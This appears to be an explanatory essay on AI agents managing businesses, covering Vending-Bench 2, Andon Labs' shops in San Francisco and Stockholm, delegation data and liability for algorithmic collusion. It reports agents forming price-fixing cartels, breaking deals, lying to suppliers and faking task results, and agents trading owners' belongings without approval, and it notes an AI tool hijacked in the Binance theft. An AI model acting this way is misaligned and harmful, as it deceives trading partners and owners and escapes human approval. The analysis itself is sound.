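Tests in real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year while suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into just over $8,000, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best model in February reached about an eighth of that. But the $63,000 is an estimate, unlike the human scores on mathematics contests, and an ordinary shopkeeper might make much less.

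In a competitive version, several agents run machines in the same place and can email each other. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That average can't be compared directly with the $8,000, because the agents competed for the same customers.

How Opus 5 won a simulated vending competition matters more than the amount. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Opus 5 went further, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It made price-fixing agreements while secretly lowering its own prices, broke 11 agreements in all, and lied to suppliers.

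Other models behaved in similar ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In one run of Vending-Bench, the model planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

In 2025 the typical mistake of the agents in these simulations was giving things away to anyone who asked. By 2026 the agents were making more money, partly by deceiving the firms they dealt with. Hendrycks predicted that competition would favour this behaviour, although here it appeared without selection over many generations of firms. A real company whose agent behaved like this might also make more money for a while but then lose its suppliers or end up in court.

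### Real shops in San Francisco and Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. By September, $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report by the news site SFGate that revenue was far below even the cost of running the AI. The shop stocked board games, paperbacks and fancy soap dispensers, and the reporter was the only customer there on a sunny afternoon. At the average rate so far, about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last until about the end of April 2027, although some of the early spending presumably went on stock and fittings that the shop won't have to buy again.

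Luna keeps track of deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk called Luna a "decent manager" who was flexible about time off, but said, "It's almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

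In August, the AI manager Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had earlier forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. The decision was therefore only partly Luna's, although headlines called this the first time an AI manager had fired a person. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on the AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

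The company's café in Stockholm got off to a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account after two weeks. The agent in charge had advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers by itself. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this story and another about the agent buying 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

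These agents lacked the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, since anyone standing in the kitchen could see that it had no stove. Such failures should be fairly easy to fix by giving the agent a camera or a list of the equipment. It is less clear how to stop an agent from stocking a shop with things few people want, a mistake human shopkeepers often make too.

A proper test of claim 5 would give similar shops to an AI, a human manager and a manager who uses AI, and compare their profits over a year or more. Andon Market has no matching shop to compare it with, so nobody knows how a person would have done with the same money in the same street. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an office market where AI agents traded employees' belongings without asking the owners to approve the deals. Those agents traded only with other agents, so the market doesn't provide this comparison either.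 Andon Labs has since offered its software for running a business to outsiders, starting with a waiting list. If many shops adopt it, researchers will be able to compare them with human-run rivals.

### How much do firms delegate already?

Firms delegate most where decisions are frequent and small. According to Clark and Ershov, developers of petrol-pricing software say that a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention. The developers have an interest in making this sound normal, but a station that changes its price many times a day could hardly have a person approve each change.

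The Anthropic Economic Index, a common source of data on language models, classifies how people use Claude. In September 2025 it reported that 77% of business use through Claude's programming interface was automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. In Claude's chat app, the share of conversations in which users handed over a complete task with little further discussion had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

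These figures are more than a year old, cover one company's customers, and measure tasks rather than decisions. A manager who tells Claude to format a price list still decides the prices, while a company that uses Claude to approve thousands of refunds a day has delegated a business decision. The index would count both as automation. Measuring delegation would require surveying businesses about who makes the final choice and how often a person changes it.

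An AI nominally runs Andon Market, but people approve its important decisions and a clerk ignores some of its instructions, so the shop delegates less than it appears to. A bank whose loan officers sign whatever the AI recommends delegates more than the shop does.

### Agents that cheat

Delegation can also create problems that a human manager wouldn't. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by faking a result instead of doing the work. The security company Gray Swan tested for this in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Rates of cheating differed greatly between models.

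Suppose that handing over a task saves a firm $30 in wages, and that each case of cheating costs it $500 to discover and put right. Delegation then pays only if the agent cheats on fewer than 6% of tasks. With Gray Swan's rates, the average result per task would be:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected cost of cheating | Gain or loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $4.00 | +$26.00 |
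| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $20.50 | +$9.50 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $40.00 | −$10.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $254.50 | −$224.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $314.00 | −$284.00 |

The dollar amounts are made up, and the cheating rates come from safety tests, so the rates in ordinary office work may be quite different. But the rates vary so much between models that the choice of model could easily determine whether a firm makes or loses money by replacing its managers. A public ranking makes it easier to choose well, so this kind of cheating is more likely to change which models firms use than to stop them from delegating decisions.

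Vending-Bench is a reminder that a firm may not want its agent to be honest with everyone. An agent that fakes its accounts harms its owner, but one that lies to a supplier may mostly harm others, so the owner has less reason to stop it.

### Who is liable when machines fix prices?

Competition law mostly depends on evidence that rivals communicated. Pricing software works without such communication, so a firm that adopts it on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most countries, even if prices rise. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could instead examine the rules inside the software, or test it in simulated markets before firms use it. For example, a program that punished every price cut by a rival would fail such a test.

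The risk is greater when competitors share a program that uses data from all of them. In 2022 and 2023, tenants and others in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits over RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. They claimed that the software had let landlords coordinate on higher prices. Plaintiffs in a similar case accused Las Vegas hotels of using shared software to do the same.

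Collusion between language models may be easier to prosecute than collusion between petrol-pricing programs. The agents in Andon Labs' competition discussed minimum prices by email, which is the sort of evidence investigators look for. If a firm's agent did this in a real market, the firm could face a cartel case even if no manager knew about the agreement. This gives firms a reason to have someone read their agents' messages, which takes time, or to stop the agents from writing to competitors at all, which takes little effort.

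### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, months of preparation included fake job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026).

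An exchange that saved $100 million a year by using AI tools would need 63 years to earn back the $6.3 billion lost in a theft on this scale. But the AI tool was only one part of the attack, and people can be deceived too, as the fake interviews show. A firm should therefore compare its risk with the tool to its risk without it. If the tool raised the yearly chance of such a theft from 1% to 2%, it would add an expected cost of $63 million a year, which is less than the $100 million saved, so the tool would still be worth using. If it raised the chance to 3%, the added cost would be $126 million a year, and the firm should drop the tool.

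Nobody can estimate these probabilities well after one case, which makes theft harder to manage than cheating. A firm can run a model through a thousand test tasks and count how often it cheats, but it can't count thefts that haven't happened. The firm's best protection may be to limit what any one tool can do, for instance by requiring two people to approve very large transfers. Such transfers are rare, so the extra approval adds little work, and the firm can still delegate the many small payments.

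### Are delegating firms winning customers from others?

None of these studies shows firms that delegate decisions to machines taking market share from firms that don't. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long workers stayed and how much they produced, but not whether the firms with better recruits grew. Clark and Ershov report margins and prices, but not how many litres each station sold. The clearest gains in their data came where every station had adopted the software, so there were no rivals without it to take customers from. Among the shops run by language models, Andon Market has been losing money, and the office shops competed mainly with a fridge of free drinks.
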